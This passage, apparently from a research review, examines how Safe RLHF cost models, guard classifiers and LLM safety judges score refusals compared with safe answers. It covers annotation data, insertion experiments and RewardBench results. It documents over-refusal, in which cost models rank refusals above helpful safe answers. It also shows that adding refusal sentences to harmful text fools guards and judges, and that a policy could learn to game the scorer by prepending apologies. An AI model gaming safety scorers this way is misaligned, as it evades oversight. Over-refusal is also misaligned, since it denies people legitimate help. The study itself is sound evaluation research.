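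The instruction gives less guidance on reasoned refusals. A reasoned refusal to help with a crime tends to contain a legal basis and moral guidelines. When someone asks how to steal from a shop, the most informative safe response probably declines, explains the penalties and suggests where to get help with food. For such prompts, the guide favours a longer refusal over a shorter one. Whether a reasoned refusal should outrank a safe substantive answer depends on the guide's other criteria.

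Between two responses of similar safety, annotators were to prefer the one with more objective evidence, a more neutral stance, a more balanced view, less legal risk and less ambiguous wording. The criteria for evidence and balance favor responses with content, while those for neutrality and legal risk favor refusals, which take no side and give no advice that anyone could be liable for.

For the question about dangerous combinations of over-the-counter medicines, the answer about paracetamol and ibuprofen should rank above a bare refusal because it contains facts and useful advice. A cautious annotator might still worry that a reader could misunderstand it, or that one of its claims is wrong. A reasoned refusal that sends the user to a pharmacist also gives advice, with less of that risk. Two careful annotators could rank these responses differently and both cite the guide.

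Several rules for the first stage also make silence the easier choice:

- **Privacy:** The model should refuse to give a person's private details even to someone who claims to be a relative.
- **Controversial subjects:** Strong subjective opinions are unsafe, while a neutral account of both sides is safe.
- **Misinformation:** On matters of safety, the guide's advice is "Either don't say it, or don't say it wrong."

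A refusal can't break any of these rules, but an informative answer can if its facts or tone are wrong. Under the rule on discrimination, however, a response to a question that contains prejudice is unsafe unless it rebuts, opposes or discourages that prejudice. A strict reading would make "I can't help with that" unsafe, although the second-stage guide calls direct refusal safe.

It is unclear how closely annotators followed these instructions. The research team checked at least 10% of each batch and required 90% agreement with its own judgements. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. These later figures are hard to reconcile with the annotators' agreement with one another, which was only 61% on harmlessness comparisons. The checks may have concentrated on safety labels, or the researchers may have accepted either order when two responses were close.

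*BeaverTails* also reports that Alpaca-7B models trained on Anthropic's data often abstained from answering or left out detail. GPT-4 rated their responses more helpful than the original Alpaca's in 64.93% of comparisons, versus 85.57% for a model trained with Safe RLHF.

The training methods also differed, so the data alone can't explain the gap. A closer comparison used the team's own data, but with one overall preference per pair and no separate cost limit. That model scored 65.07%, almost the same as the one trained on Anthropic's data. Safe RLHF's higher score may therefore come more from separating the two judgements than from better examples. The researchers did not report how often any of the models abstained.

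### Which pairs trained the Safe RLHF cost models

Dai and colleagues collected new data in each of their three training rounds and published the number of response pairs by safety label. Few pairs contain one safe and one unsafe response, so the data do not mainly compare unsafe compliance with refusals.

| Round | Both safe | One safe, one unsafe | Both unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,811 (40.9%) | 4,837 (15.4%) | 13,687 (43.7%) | 31,335 |
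| 2 | 18,786 (61.5%) | 5,398 (17.7%) | 6,339 (20.8%) | 30,523 |
| 3 | 27,639 (83.0%) | 3,688 (11.1%) | 1,973 (5.9%) | 33,300 |

Mixed pairs make up at most 18% of the comparisons in any round, so the share that compare a refusal with an unsafe response can be no higher. Pairs of two safe responses outnumber mixed pairs by more than two to one in the first round and by more than seven to one in the third. Annotators ranked those safe responses using their own judgement, guided by the instructions on advice, evidence and legal risk.

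That doesn't remove the contrast between safe and unsafe responses from training, because the loss also uses the safety label of each response in a pair. A cost model can therefore learn to associate apologies with "safe" labels even if no apology is ever paired with a harmful answer. The pair counts limit how much of the shortcut could come from comparisons, but it could still come from the labels.

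The counts also suggest that a model could take a different shortcut and judge a response by its prompt. In the first round, 49% of the responses in these pairs were safe. If the labels within each pair had been independent, about half of the pairs would have had one safe and one unsafe response, but only 15% did. Responses to the same prompt usually shared a label, so the prompt alone must have predicted the label well.

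A cost model could therefore lower its loss by giving high scores to anything that follows a nasty question. This would raise the scores of refusals rather than lower them. It might explain mistakes like the one Pandit and colleagues found, where a warning against social engineering scored on the unsafe side of zero.

### Safe answers to ordinary and sensitive prompts

Dai and colleagues report that prompts unrelated to safety made up 27% of the total in the first round, 30% in the second and 27% in the third. Almost any normal answer to such a prompt is safe, and few would be refusals. The cost model was therefore trained on many safe responses without refusal wording, unlike the model in the two-feature example.

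This may not protect safe answers to sensitive questions. A network that can recognise sensitive prompts could learn to rate any normal answer to an ordinary request as safe, but only refusals as safe when the prompt is sensitive. It would then rate recipes and travel tips as safe and a helpful answer about drug interactions as unsafe. To prevent that, the data need to include safe, substantive answers to sensitive prompts.

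Some pairs could have contained refusals. If every prompt had produced the same number of pairs, about 8,500 pairs in the first round would have come from prompts unrelated to safety. Even if both responses were safe in all of those, about 4,300 pairs of two safe responses would remain for safety-related prompts. The same calculation leaves about 18,600 in the third round. In these pairs, annotators could have ranked a refusal against an informative answer or against another refusal.

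Refusals probably became more common over time among the responses annotators compared. Each round's responses came from the latest version of the model, which from the second round onwards had already been trained against a cost model. If the first cost model favoured refusals even slightly, the model trained against it would have refused more often. The next round's annotators would then have seen more refusals and fewer substantive answers, and an instruction to prefer informative answers has no effect when every response is a refusal.

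The published examples are consistent with such a drift but can't establish it. Dai and colleagues print five prompts with the final model's responses. The model declines all five, beginning four of its responses with "I cannot", and gives reasons each time. One would expect this style from training on the annotation guide, but refusals are unsurprising here because the researchers chose prompts on which earlier versions of the model had failed.

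One of the five shows how the definition of harm can reduce the number of safe answers. The prompt asks for the advantages of restricting access to education. The second-round model replied that restrictions could maintain standards, direct resources to those who need them and reduce overcrowding. Dai and colleagues count this as a successful attack, and the final model refuses the request. Many teachers would accept a similar question as an essay topic, provided the essay also covered the objections. If annotators label one-sided answers like this unsafe, only a more balanced answer could train the cost model to rate discussion of the subject as safe.

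The changing mix also makes the cost models' accuracy harder to interpret. The third-round model correctly predicted 85.88% of the safety labels in its test data. In that round's pairs, about 88.5% of responses were safe. If the test data had the same mix, a model that labeled every response safe would have been right more often. A model can have high overall accuracy on such data and still make serious mistakes on the rarer kinds of response.

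### What PKU-SafeRLHF changed

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) expanded the earlier work to 265,000 labelled responses and 166,800 preference comparisons. It also increased the number of harm categories from 14 to 19, adding subjects such as cybercrime, copyright and mental manipulation. Humans and an AI system annotated the data together, which the team says made the labels more consistent.

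The main addition was a severity level for unsafe responses:

| Level | Typical harm |
|---|---|
| Minor | Brief, limited harm to individuals, who recover without outside help |
| Moderate | Usually illegal; serious harm to individuals or limited harm to groups, and requires government or professional intervention |
| Severe | Widespread and lasting harm, usually to groups, that takes national or international resources to repair |

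These levels help a scorer distinguish an insult from instructions for a bombing, but they don't rank safe responses against each other, because a bare refusal and a good answer about medicines both fall outside the scale.

Ji and colleagues also tested whether the cost model's scores matched human safety grades. On their scale, a grade of 3 or lower meant unsafe, and the model's zero point fell between grades 3 and 4. That supports using zero as the line between safe and unsafe, but the model could still rank the responses below zero in any order.

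Changes in how the team produced prompts and responses may matter more for refusals. Language models wrote most of the prompts, and the team asked for versions that ranged from minor to severe harm in each category. Milder prompts are more likely to have a safe substantive answer. For each prompt, the team generated one response at the model's default settings and ten more with greater randomness, then selected responses that were well written and differed from one another. This selection would have filtered out near-duplicate apologies, so it probably reduced repetition among refusals.

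The responses came from three Alpaca models, which the researchers had built by fine-tuning base models on general instructions. They avoided finished chat models, partly so that other researchers could trace how training changed a model's behaviour. This choice may also have left the dataset with fewer of the stock refusals that safety-trained chatbots produce.

### The missing count of refusals

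Neither *BeaverTails* nor Dai and colleagues report how many of their safe responses are refusals. The share of responses labeled safe doesn't show this, because the label covers apologies, legal warnings, slang lists and a misplaced account of a Ukrainian election. The number of pairs with two safe responses doesn't show it either, because those responses could be mostly refusals or include hardly any.

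The count matters because Feng and colleagues found that guard models trained on more varied safe responses relied less on refusal wording. Both Peking University teams released their data, so other researchers could classify the responses to get this count. They would need to separate sensitive prompts from ordinary ones and bare refusals from reasoned ones. They would also have to decide whether a partial answer counts as a refusal, as it does under the *WildGuard* rules.

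The most useful figures would be the number of pairs that compare a refusal with a safe, substantive answer to the same sensitive prompt, and how often annotators judged the refusal less harmful. If they usually did, the low harmfulness scores for refusals would reflect the annotators' judgement, which would contradict the guide. If they usually judged the answer less harmful, or if such pairs were rare, the explanation would have to lie in the labels or in how the network generalises.

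## Experiments that add refusal wording to a fixed response

Researchers test what a trained cost model has learned about refusals by scoring a response, adding refusal wording to it and scoring it again. The request and the original response stay the same, so if the score changes by more than chance would explain, the added words caused the change. Counting the refusals in the training data would show only what the model had the chance to learn.

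Ordinary test data can't separate the effect of wording from the effect of content, because refusals rarely contain anything harmful. A scorer that responds to harm and one that responds to apologies would both rate most refusals as safe. As in the two-feature example, their ratings would differ on harmful text with refusal wording, so the experiment creates such text.

### What the design controls for

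Adding any sentence might change a scorer's verdict, even if the sentence doesn't express a refusal, so careful studies also insert neutral sentences. Some scorers give different verdicts on the same text from one run to the next, so researchers also need to know how often that happens.

Yes-or-no verdicts capture only part of the effect of refusal wording. If the wording lowered the score of every harmful response by 3 and the threshold were zero, the verdict would change for a response at +2 but not for one at +8. The share of changed verdicts therefore shows how often the wording changes the outcome, but not how much it changes the score.

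One could object that a refusal sentence adds meaning to a response, since it tells the reader that the speaker disapproves. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) similarly say in *reWordBench* that even a much smaller change, such as putting quotation marks around an answer, could justify a slightly lower score for style. The objection is weak when a judge must decide whether a response is harmful, because a reader who wants the instructions can skip the refusal sentence. It is stronger when the judge must decide which of two harmful responses is safer and they differ only in that sentence.

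Rewriting a whole response gives less control than adding a sentence, because a rewrite can blur or drop details. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), a language model rewrote responses in three styles. Three safety classifiers, including WildGuard, missed more of the harmful responses in one style, with increases of 12 to 24 percentage points, while another style slightly improved accuracy. The rewriting had almost no effect on human judgements.

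### Guard models and their training data

Feng and colleagues first counted the refusals among responses to harmful prompts in the training data for two families of guard model, WildGuard and GuardReasoner. In WildGuardMix, the training set for WildGuard, all 10,651 refusals are labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, the training set for GuardReasoner, 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.6%) are labeled "harmful".

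This pattern probably comes from how developers build such datasets. They often get harmless responses from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse harmful prompts, and harmful responses from models without that training. Neither source produces many responses that refuse and then help anyway.

By the same counts, 18% of the harmless responses to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix and 13% of those in GR-Train aren't refusals. Training on WildGuardMix could therefore teach a guard that a response can be safe without refusing, but not that a response to a harmful prompt can refuse and still be harmful.

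Feng and colleagues then tested nine guards from six families, ranging from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. They inserted short refusal sentences before, between or after the existing sentences of harmful responses. Their main test set, WildGuardTest, has 282 harmful responses.

They counted a detection failure when a guard flagged the original response as harmful but classified it as harmless with at least one of three refusal sentences added. The failure rate is the number of these failures divided by the number of harmful responses in the test set, including those the guard had missed from the start. They calculated a control rate the same way with three other sentences: an unrelated fact, a general remark about safety and an announcement that the requested information follows. This gave refusals and controls the same number of chances to change each verdict.

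The results below are for sentences at the start of the response.

| Guard | Training data | Failures with refusal sentences | Failures with control sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| LlamaGuard3 1B | Undisclosed | 18.09% | 4.61% |
| LlamaGuard3 8B | Undisclosed | 6.38% | 4.26% |
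| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Undisclosed | 8.87% | 4.96% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Undisclosed | 6.03% | 3.90% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.93% | 3.55% |

WildGuard's result is worse than it looks because it caught only 67% of the harmful responses in their original form. The refusal sentences reversed more than half of those correct verdicts, while the control sentences reversed almost none. Inserting a fragment of a refusal sentence that didn't express a refusal on its own changed no verdicts.

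At the other extreme, the two Nemotron guards failed about as often with control sentences as with refusals. The difference was about one response for the 8B guard and four for the 4B guard. Their training data, Aegis2, includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses that explain the harm, offer other help or redirect the conversation, as well as direct refusals. Most of these are closer to reasoned refusals than to safe, full answers, so a dataset may not need many full answers to weaken the association between stock refusal phrases and safety.

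The contrast fits the idea that narrow training data creates the shortcut, but the comparison is observational. Feng and colleagues compared finished guards, which differ in more than their training data. For example, some guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and developers built the guards from different language models. A proper test would train the same network twice, with and without the varied safe responses.

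Model size can't explain the whole contrast, because the 4B Nemotron guard was much less sensitive than the 7B WildGuard. Unfamiliar test data probably doesn't explain WildGuard's sensitivity either, since WildGuardTest comes from the same project as the model's training data.

WildGuard's failure rate was also high on other test sets, at 54.82% on the Aegis2 test set and 45.24% on 1,733 harmful responses from *BeaverTails*. The effect therefore occurs in more than one collection of harmful text, including material much like that used to train the Safe RLHF cost models.

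### Size and refusal labels

Feng and colleagues tested small and large versions of GuardReasoner, LlamaGuard3 and Qwen3Guard. Averaged over two test sets and three insertion positions, the small versions failed 6.27, 7.46 and 7.00 percentage points more often, respectively. The small version did worse in 16 of the 18 comparisons. The Safe RLHF cost model has seven billion parameters, which is close to the size of the larger versions, but WildGuard is just as large and had the worst results of all.

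Refusal wording can change a guard's judgement of harm without changing its judgement of whether the response is a refusal. Five of the guards report both. When an added refusal sentence changed a verdict from harmful to harmless, the refusal label also changed in 66% of cases for the small GuardReasoner but in only 19% for the large Qwen3Guard. Mistaking the whole response for a refusal should change both outputs, so it doesn't explain many of these verdict changes.

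### Switching off the shortcut

Feng and colleagues looked for the parts of each network that produced the effect, to see whether they could remove it. They worked on seven guards, leaving out the two Nemotron models because these had little to repair. For most guards, they collected 300 examples in which a refusal sentence had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and added 150 ordinary refusals and compliant responses whose verdicts should not change.

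An optimisation procedure then searched for attention heads and neurons that contributed to the wrong verdicts but that the guard did not need for the ordinary examples. The team permanently switched these off and left the other weights unchanged. The procedure removed between 0.7% and 8.6% of the heads and neurons, depending on the guard.

The average failure rate on WildGuardTest fell from 16.39% to 3.44%. It fell by a similar proportion on the Aegis2 test set and BeaverTails, neither of which the procedure had used. The repair also reduced failures on average at insertion positions it had not been trained on. The guards remained about as good at recognising real refusals, with F1 scores on that task changing by no more than 2.11 points.

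This is stronger evidence about mechanism than the comparison of training sets, because the researchers changed the network and observed the result. At least some of the components that link refusal wording to a "harmless" verdict are separate from those that recognise refusals. But the separation is incomplete. Switching off only neurons in WildGuard reduced failures to zero, but it also lowered the model's F1 score for detecting harm from 75.85 to 41.56.

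The repair also seems to have made some guards stricter overall. The large LlamaGuard3 caught 77% of harmful responses afterwards, up from 62%. Published F1 scores imply that the share of its "harmful" verdicts that were correct fell from about 83% to 71%, and the small version's share from about 70% to 56%. Some of the guards' lower failure rate may therefore come from labeling more responses harmful in general. In a cost model, that side effect would raise the scores of safe answers.

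### LLM judges and apologies

Judges that compare two responses perform a task closer to the comparisons used to train a cost model. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Hongyu Chen and Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant of the AI company Cohere tested 11 LLM judges from five model families. Safety specialists wrote 576 prompts on misinformation, child sexual abuse material, toxicity, sexually explicit content and self-harm. Several language models generated the responses, which formed 2,303 pairs, half of them on child sexual abuse material.

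In the tie test, each judge compared a response with the same response with an apology added. The judge could choose either version or call a tie, and a tie was the correct answer. The score is the percentage of comparisons won by the version with the apology minus the percentage won by the original. It runs from −100 to +100, and a judge that ignores apologies scores 0.

The other test used pairs of responses from different models. The researchers recorded how often the judge rated one model's response safer, then added an apology to all of that model's responses and measured the change in this win rate. They repeated this for the other model and averaged the two changes. In both tests, they swapped the order of the responses to cancel out any preference for the one shown first.

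| Judge | Tie test: net preference for apology | Real pairs: change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 |
| GPT-4o mini | +76 | +12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 |
| Llama 3 8B | +48 | +12 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | +4 |
| Mistral 8x7B | +40 | +5 |
| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 |

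Nine of the judges favoured the apology in the tie test, most of them strongly. Command R Plus showed almost no preference. Command R, a smaller model from the same company, usually rated the apologetic version less safe when it didn't call a tie. A preference for apologies is therefore common, but training can produce the opposite.

The effects on real pairs were much smaller because the responses in the tie test had nothing else to distinguish them, so even a tiny preference for apologies could decide every comparison. GPT-4 Turbo's score of +97 shows that it favored the apology almost every time, not that it gave the apology much weight. Real pairs differ in other ways, and those differences usually outweighed the apology. Changing the order of the responses could matter more than the apology, and it shifted Claude 3 Haiku's results by 29 points.

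Even so, a shift of 10 to 15 points can change which of two similar models looks safer. But adding a closing offer of further help, which also often accompanies refusals, moved no judge by more than 2 points on real pairs.

Agreement with human annotators did not show which judges were swayed by apologies. Command R Plus agreed with the annotators only 62% of the time, tied for the lowest figure, yet apologies affected it the least. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with them 67% of the time and was affected the most. This would be expected if apologies and safety usually occur together in the test data, because a judge can then match the annotators' verdict by relying on the apology.

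### Newer judges

The models in that study date from 2023 and 2024. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, ran a similar experiment on eight judges, including newer ones. They took 300 harmful responses and 300 refusals from a public collection of attacks on chatbots, surrounded them with nine fixed pieces of text, and checked by computer that every byte of the original was unchanged. They also had most judges score unaltered responses three times to measure how often each gave inconsistent results.

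One of the nine texts contained refusal wording. It changed 19.9% of the correct "unsafe" verdicts from GPT-4o mini, which contradicted itself on only 0.5% of unaltered responses. GPT-4o mini was also in the Cohere study, so two independent experiments found that it responds to refusal wording. Among the other systems:

- Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta, changed 8.3% of its correct verdicts.
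- DeepSeek's chat model changed 3.5%, which is less than its own rate of self-contradiction.
- Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b all changed less than 1%.

Newer judges can apparently resist refusal wording, although the study covers few of them and none of the largest models. The added text both refused and reframed the harmful material, so the refusal may not explain the whole effect. Another of the nine texts contained no refusal but still changed 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's correct verdicts.

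Two annotators checked 145 of the altered responses and found the content unchanged in every case. They confirmed 90 of 100 changed verdicts as errors by the judge. In the other ten, the benchmark had labelled the response a refusal even though it contained usable harmful content. One annotator was an author of the study, and the other checked only 40 items.

When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4o mini, acting as the judge, to ignore tone and framing and grade only harmful content that someone could act on, the effect of the refusal text fell from 19.9% to 1.7%. The original instructions had already warned that a response can begin with a refusal and still be unsafe, but that warning alone didn't prevent the effect.

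Better instructions don't always correct an LLM judge. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and found that most kept applying their own standard of what is unsafe when the prompt gave a different definition. The study did not test apologies. A cost model can't be corrected this way at all, because its criteria come entirely from training and it has no written instructions to revise.

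### How far the results carry over to cost models

None of these experiments tested a cost model. The guards learn from safety labels, as the Safe RLHF cost model does, but their training data may differ. Safe RLHF's second-round annotators judged responses from the model that gave the half-refusing reply about murder weapons, so they probably labelled some refusals "unsafe". Even a modest number of such labels would give a cost model evidence that refusals are not always safe. WildGuard's training data contained no such evidence.

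Reward models, like cost models, learn a continuous score from comparisons. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length or jargon. Four reward models trained on the same collection of preferences disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. The researchers also found imbalances in the training data. For example, when only one of two responses used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. Further training on counterexamples cut the average disagreement across all features from 39.4% to 32.5%.

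In *reWordBench*, small changes that should not affect the ranking lowered a standard reward model's accuracy on safety comparisons from 84.6% to 75.3%. A model trained to score paraphrases alike dropped by 5.8 points instead of 9.2, but it started from a lower accuracy and ended at 73.1%, below the standard model. The two studies of reward models show that scorers trained on comparisons can depend on surface features. Neither study added refusal wording, so they don't show that refusal is one of those features.

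Surface features could also raise the cost of a refusal. Pandit and colleagues attribute the Safe RLHF cost model's errors to alarming keywords, which a refusal may repeat when it explains what it won't do. In one of their examples, a response that tells a novelist to have a character call a locksmith scores 0.80, where any score above zero means unsafe. They didn't vary the wording while keeping the content fixed, so the keywords are a plausible but unproven explanation.

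A larger limitation is that these findings don't show that refusals outrank safe answers, because Feng and colleagues measured what refusal wording does to harmful text. In the two-feature example, a model that is too lenient with harmful text containing refusal wording must also score safe answers above bare refusals, but a real network need not. It could score every refusal as safe and everything else by its content. Such a network would fail the insertion test badly and still give a bare refusal and a good answer about medicines the same score.

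That rule would fit WildGuardMix well, since it accounts for both the harmless refusals and the harmless responses that don't refuse. The tie test is also inconclusive, because its published results combine safe and harmful responses, and because adding an apology to a useful answer doesn't make it a refusal.

If a cost model did have this shortcut, the policy might learn to add apologies to harmful responses rather than to over-refuse. Suppose that refusal wording lowers a response's cost by 3 and leaves its reward unchanged. In Safe RLHF, the wording then adds 3λ to the value of any response, including a harmful one. The policy could get that gain by adding an apology and keeping the content, which would produce more replies like the one about murder weapons. It would move towards bare refusals only if their cost was low enough to make up for their lower reward.

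A direct test would take safe substantive answers and harmful responses to the same prompts, add refusal wording and neutral sentences to both, and record the change in cost score. It would also score a bare refusal of each prompt. Because a cost model returns a number, the test would detect changes among safe responses that don't show up in a guard's yes-or-no output. The test could be inexpensive, since Zhou and colleagues spent less than $10 on model access for their whole experiment and the Safe RLHF cost models are public.

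## How trained cost models score refusals and safe answers

The Safe RLHF cost model scored refusals as less harmful than safe answers to the same questions in about two-thirds of one published benchmark's comparisons. This supports the claim that refusals tend to outrank safe answers, at least for that model, but it doesn't show that the wording of refusals is the cause.

### Accuracy on Safe RLHF's own test data

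Dai and colleagues measured their cost models' ranking accuracy and safety classification accuracy. Ranking accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model gives a higher cost to the response annotators judged more harmful. Safety classification accuracy is the share of responses whose cost has the sign that matches their safety label. The team also trained a "unified" cost model on a balanced sample from all three rounds to compare its policies on one scale.

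| Cost model | Ranking accuracy | Safety classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 74.47% | 95.62% |
| Round 2 | 76.07% | 84.54% |
| Round 3 | 74.17% | 85.88% |
| Unified | 70.44% | 85.83% |

Classification accuracy can't show how refusals rank, because it treats all scores below zero alike. A model that gave refusals −10 and safe answers −1 would be just as accurate as one that gave both −5. The drop in accuracy after the first round is probably due to harder test data, since from then on researchers wrote prompts to expose the policy's remaining weaknesses.

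Ranking accuracy depends partly on how the model orders safe responses, but it averages over every kind of pair. In the third round, 83% of the pairs contained two safe responses. If the test data had the same mix, the model must have ordered at least 69% of those pairs as the annotators did, even if all its mistakes were on those pairs. It had therefore learned something about how annotators rank safe responses.

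A cost model could reach 69% accuracy on pairs of safe responses without learning to rank refusals against safe answers correctly. If one in ten of those pairs compared a refusal with a safe answer, the model could get every one of them wrong and still reach 69% by ordering 77% of the others correctly. Accuracy also measures agreement with annotators, so if they had favoured refusals against the guide's advice, a cost model that did the same would have scored higher.

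### Refusals and answers in RewardBench

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced RewardBench in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. It contains 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A scorer is correct when it favours the better response, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. They tested more than 80 models on it, including the first-round Safe RLHF cost model and its companion reward model.

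| Section | Cost model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 61.7 | 81.8 |
| Hard chat | 42.3 | 28.7 |
| Safety | 81.8 | 29.4 |
| Reasoning | 54.8 | 34.6 |

Only the safety section is a good test of a cost model. In the other sections, the worse response usually has a flaw unrelated to harm, such as a bug in a program, which a cost model isn't trained to detect. The reward model's low safety score is expected, because its annotators judged only helpfulness.

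The safety section combines five sets of prompts, and the cost model's results on them differ sharply.

| Set | Prompts | Better response | Cost model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 100 | Refusal | 99.0% | 3.0% |
| Offensive requests | 100 | Refusal | 100.0% | 28.0% |
| XSTest, should refuse | 154 | Full or partial refusal | 99.4% | 15.6% |
| XSTest, should answer | 250 | Answer | 35.2% | 78.8% |
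| Do Not Answer | 136 | Harmless reply | 76.5% | 19.1% |

Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote the XSTest prompts in 2023 to detect over-refusal. The should-answer prompts are safe but contain words that sound dangerous, as in a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. For each one, Lambert and colleagues paired an answer with a full or partial refusal. Both responses are safe, so this set is the closest existing test of whether refusals score below safe answers. Each should-refuse prompt comes with a refusal and an unsafe compliant response, so these prompts show only that the cost model can tell the two apart.

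The published safety averages obscure the cost model's weakest result. The researchers describe weighting each set by its number of prompts, which gives the cost model an average of 73.5, not the published 81.8. Swapping the prompt counts of the two XSTest sets reproduces both the 81.8 and the reward model's published 29.4, which should be 37.6. The calculation therefore seems to have given too little weight to the set on which the cost model did worst.

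### How strongly the cost model favours refusals

An accuracy of 35.2% means the cost model scored the answer as less harmful in 88 of the 250 pairs and the refusal as less harmful in the other 162. With that many pairs, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so chance can't explain the result.

A cost model that measures only harm should give two harmless responses nearly equal scores. Tiny differences would then decide their order, so the right target for its accuracy is about 50%, not the benchmark's ideal of 100%. Under the annotation guide, annotators had to rank an informative safe response above a bare refusal, which implies a somewhat higher target. The cost model's actual accuracy is below even the 50% target.

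The real result also falls well short of a consistent preference for refusals. The even-split version of the two-feature model would score the refusal lower in every pair and get 0%. A model would match the real result if it scored the refusal lower in 30% of the pairs and ranked the rest at random. This is only an illustration, since the real preference could be weak and spread across all the pairs.

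Other scorers do well on both XSTest sets. GPT-4 Turbo, used as an LLM judge, ranked 94.2% of the should-refuse pairs and 97.6% of the should-answer pairs correctly. Starling-RM-34B, a general reward model, scored 97.4% and 93.6%. These results show that a scorer can recognise dangerous requests without preferring refusals everywhere. However, these scorers can also reward an answer for being useful, so a pure measure of harm might behave differently.

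Safe RLHF uses a reward model to reward useful answers, and that model scored the answer above the refusal in 78.8% of the should-answer pairs. The response the policy learns to give depends on λ and on the size of the reward and cost gaps between the two responses. Accuracy measures only which response scores better, so a refusal that scores better by 0.1 counts the same as one that scores better by 10, although the smaller gap would hardly affect training.

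Three features of the test limit what follows from it:

- **The refusals vary.** They came from several chat models, and when none of them refused, the researchers inserted "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." The result therefore mixes bare, reasoned and partial refusals.
- **The prompts only sound dangerous.** A question about drug interactions has a real, if small, potential for misuse, which a question about frozen software lacks. The cost model might favour refusals more strongly on such prompts.
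- **The responses are unlike the training data.** The cost model learned from responses by Alpaca-7B, while those in the benchmark came from models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2.

There is some evidence that unfamiliar responses affect the scores. In two sets of ordinary chat prompts, the cost model gave the better score to the stronger of two language models in 67% and 75% of pairs. When the weaker model was Alpaca-7B and the stronger one was GPT-4 Turbo, that fell to 43%. The cost model may score familiar text as safer, or it may give better scores to Alpaca's replies because they are shorter. Either tendency could change the result for a policy that writes like Alpaca.

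The cost model's accuracy was 76.5% on the Do Not Answer set, where the safe reply can be any harmless response, and 99% or more where the safe reply was a refusal. This gap may not be further evidence of a preference for refusals, because the set is hard for most scorers, including GPT-4 Turbo, which got 61.8%. The set's harmful responses may just be harder to recognise.

### Checking the sign and repeating the run

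RewardBench treats a higher score as better, but a higher cost means more harm, so the researchers reversed the sign of the cost. Otherwise, every result for the cost model would have been inverted.

The results make a sign error unlikely. If the sign were wrong, 99.4% on the should-refuse set would mean that the cost model rated refusals as more harmful than unsafe compliance in 153 of 154 pairs, which a model that matched 95.62% of safety labels in its own test would be unlikely to do. The benchmark's code repository, which AI2 (the Allen Institute for AI) maintains, also lists an early update described as "fix beaver cost model". Beaver is the Peking University team's name for its models.

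A later rerun also suggests that the benchmark reverses the sign of the cost model's scores. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* reports that, across 985 pairs of ordinary chat replies, the cost model averaged 3.61 for the replies marked as better and 3.77 for the others. On the original scale, ordinary replies should mostly score below zero. In an example published by PKU-Alignment, the team's account for sharing models, the unified cost model gives a friendly greeting −7.66.

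With the sign flipped back, the two groups of chat replies had average costs of about −3.6 and −3.8. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 3.5, so if they followed a bell curve, about 15% of ordinary replies would score above zero, which is the unsafe side. This estimate is rough, because some replies in the collection may be harmful, and Lambert and colleagues found that few scorers produce bell-shaped scores.

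The cost model's exact accuracy is less certain than its tendency to give refusals a lower cost. The repository also contains a second set of results for the same model, with 100% accuracy on the should-refuse prompts and 28.4% on the should-answer prompts. In that set, the refusal had the lower cost in 72% of the should-answer pairs, compared with 65% in the published results.

Interconnects attributes errors of 1–3% on most results to small numerical differences, such as those caused by changing the number of responses processed at once. These can't explain the whole change, because the same model's accuracy on mathematics pairs fell from 46.5% to 29.5% between the two sets of results. The runs probably differed in their settings. Both sets of results still show a preference for refusals.

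### Refusal wording or alarming words

The XSTest result could come from how the cost model scores certain words and have nothing to do with refusals. An answer about killing a program will probably repeat the word "kill", while "Sorry, but I can't assist with that" repeats nothing from the prompt. A cost model would give the refusal a lower score if it raised the score of any response containing alarming words, or if it lowered the score of any response containing an apology. The prompt alone can't explain why the refusal scores lower, because both responses share it.

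Pandit and colleagues blame the two errors mentioned earlier on words such as "lock picking", "dangerous" and "unethical". One error was the score of 0.80 for advice to call a locksmith. The other was the score of 0.70 for a reply telling a user who wanted sensitive information from government databases that social engineering is dangerous and unethical.

That reply is a refusal but didn't get a low cost, which is evidence against the idea that declining is enough to get one. Its explanation names the danger, which fits the theory that alarming words raise the cost.

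Two other explanations also fit. The response opens with "No" and contains neither an apology nor "I cannot", so a shortcut tied to those stock phrases might not have applied. The user has also stated a harmful goal, and a cost model that scores responses partly on their prompts would give any response to it a higher score. Replacing "dangerous and unethical" with milder words and scoring the response again would separate the effect of those words from the other two explanations.

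How serious the errors are depends on the scale. Safe RLHF costs are unbounded, and in Dai and colleagues' test data they ran from roughly −20 to 20. If 0.80 and 0.70 are raw costs, both responses are barely above zero, the threshold for harmful. If a sigmoid converted the costs to a scale from 0 to 1, the raw costs would be about +1.4 and +0.8, which are also close to the threshold. But if the conversion was linear, with −20 mapped to 0 and 20 to 1, the raw costs would be +12 and +8, which are confident errors.

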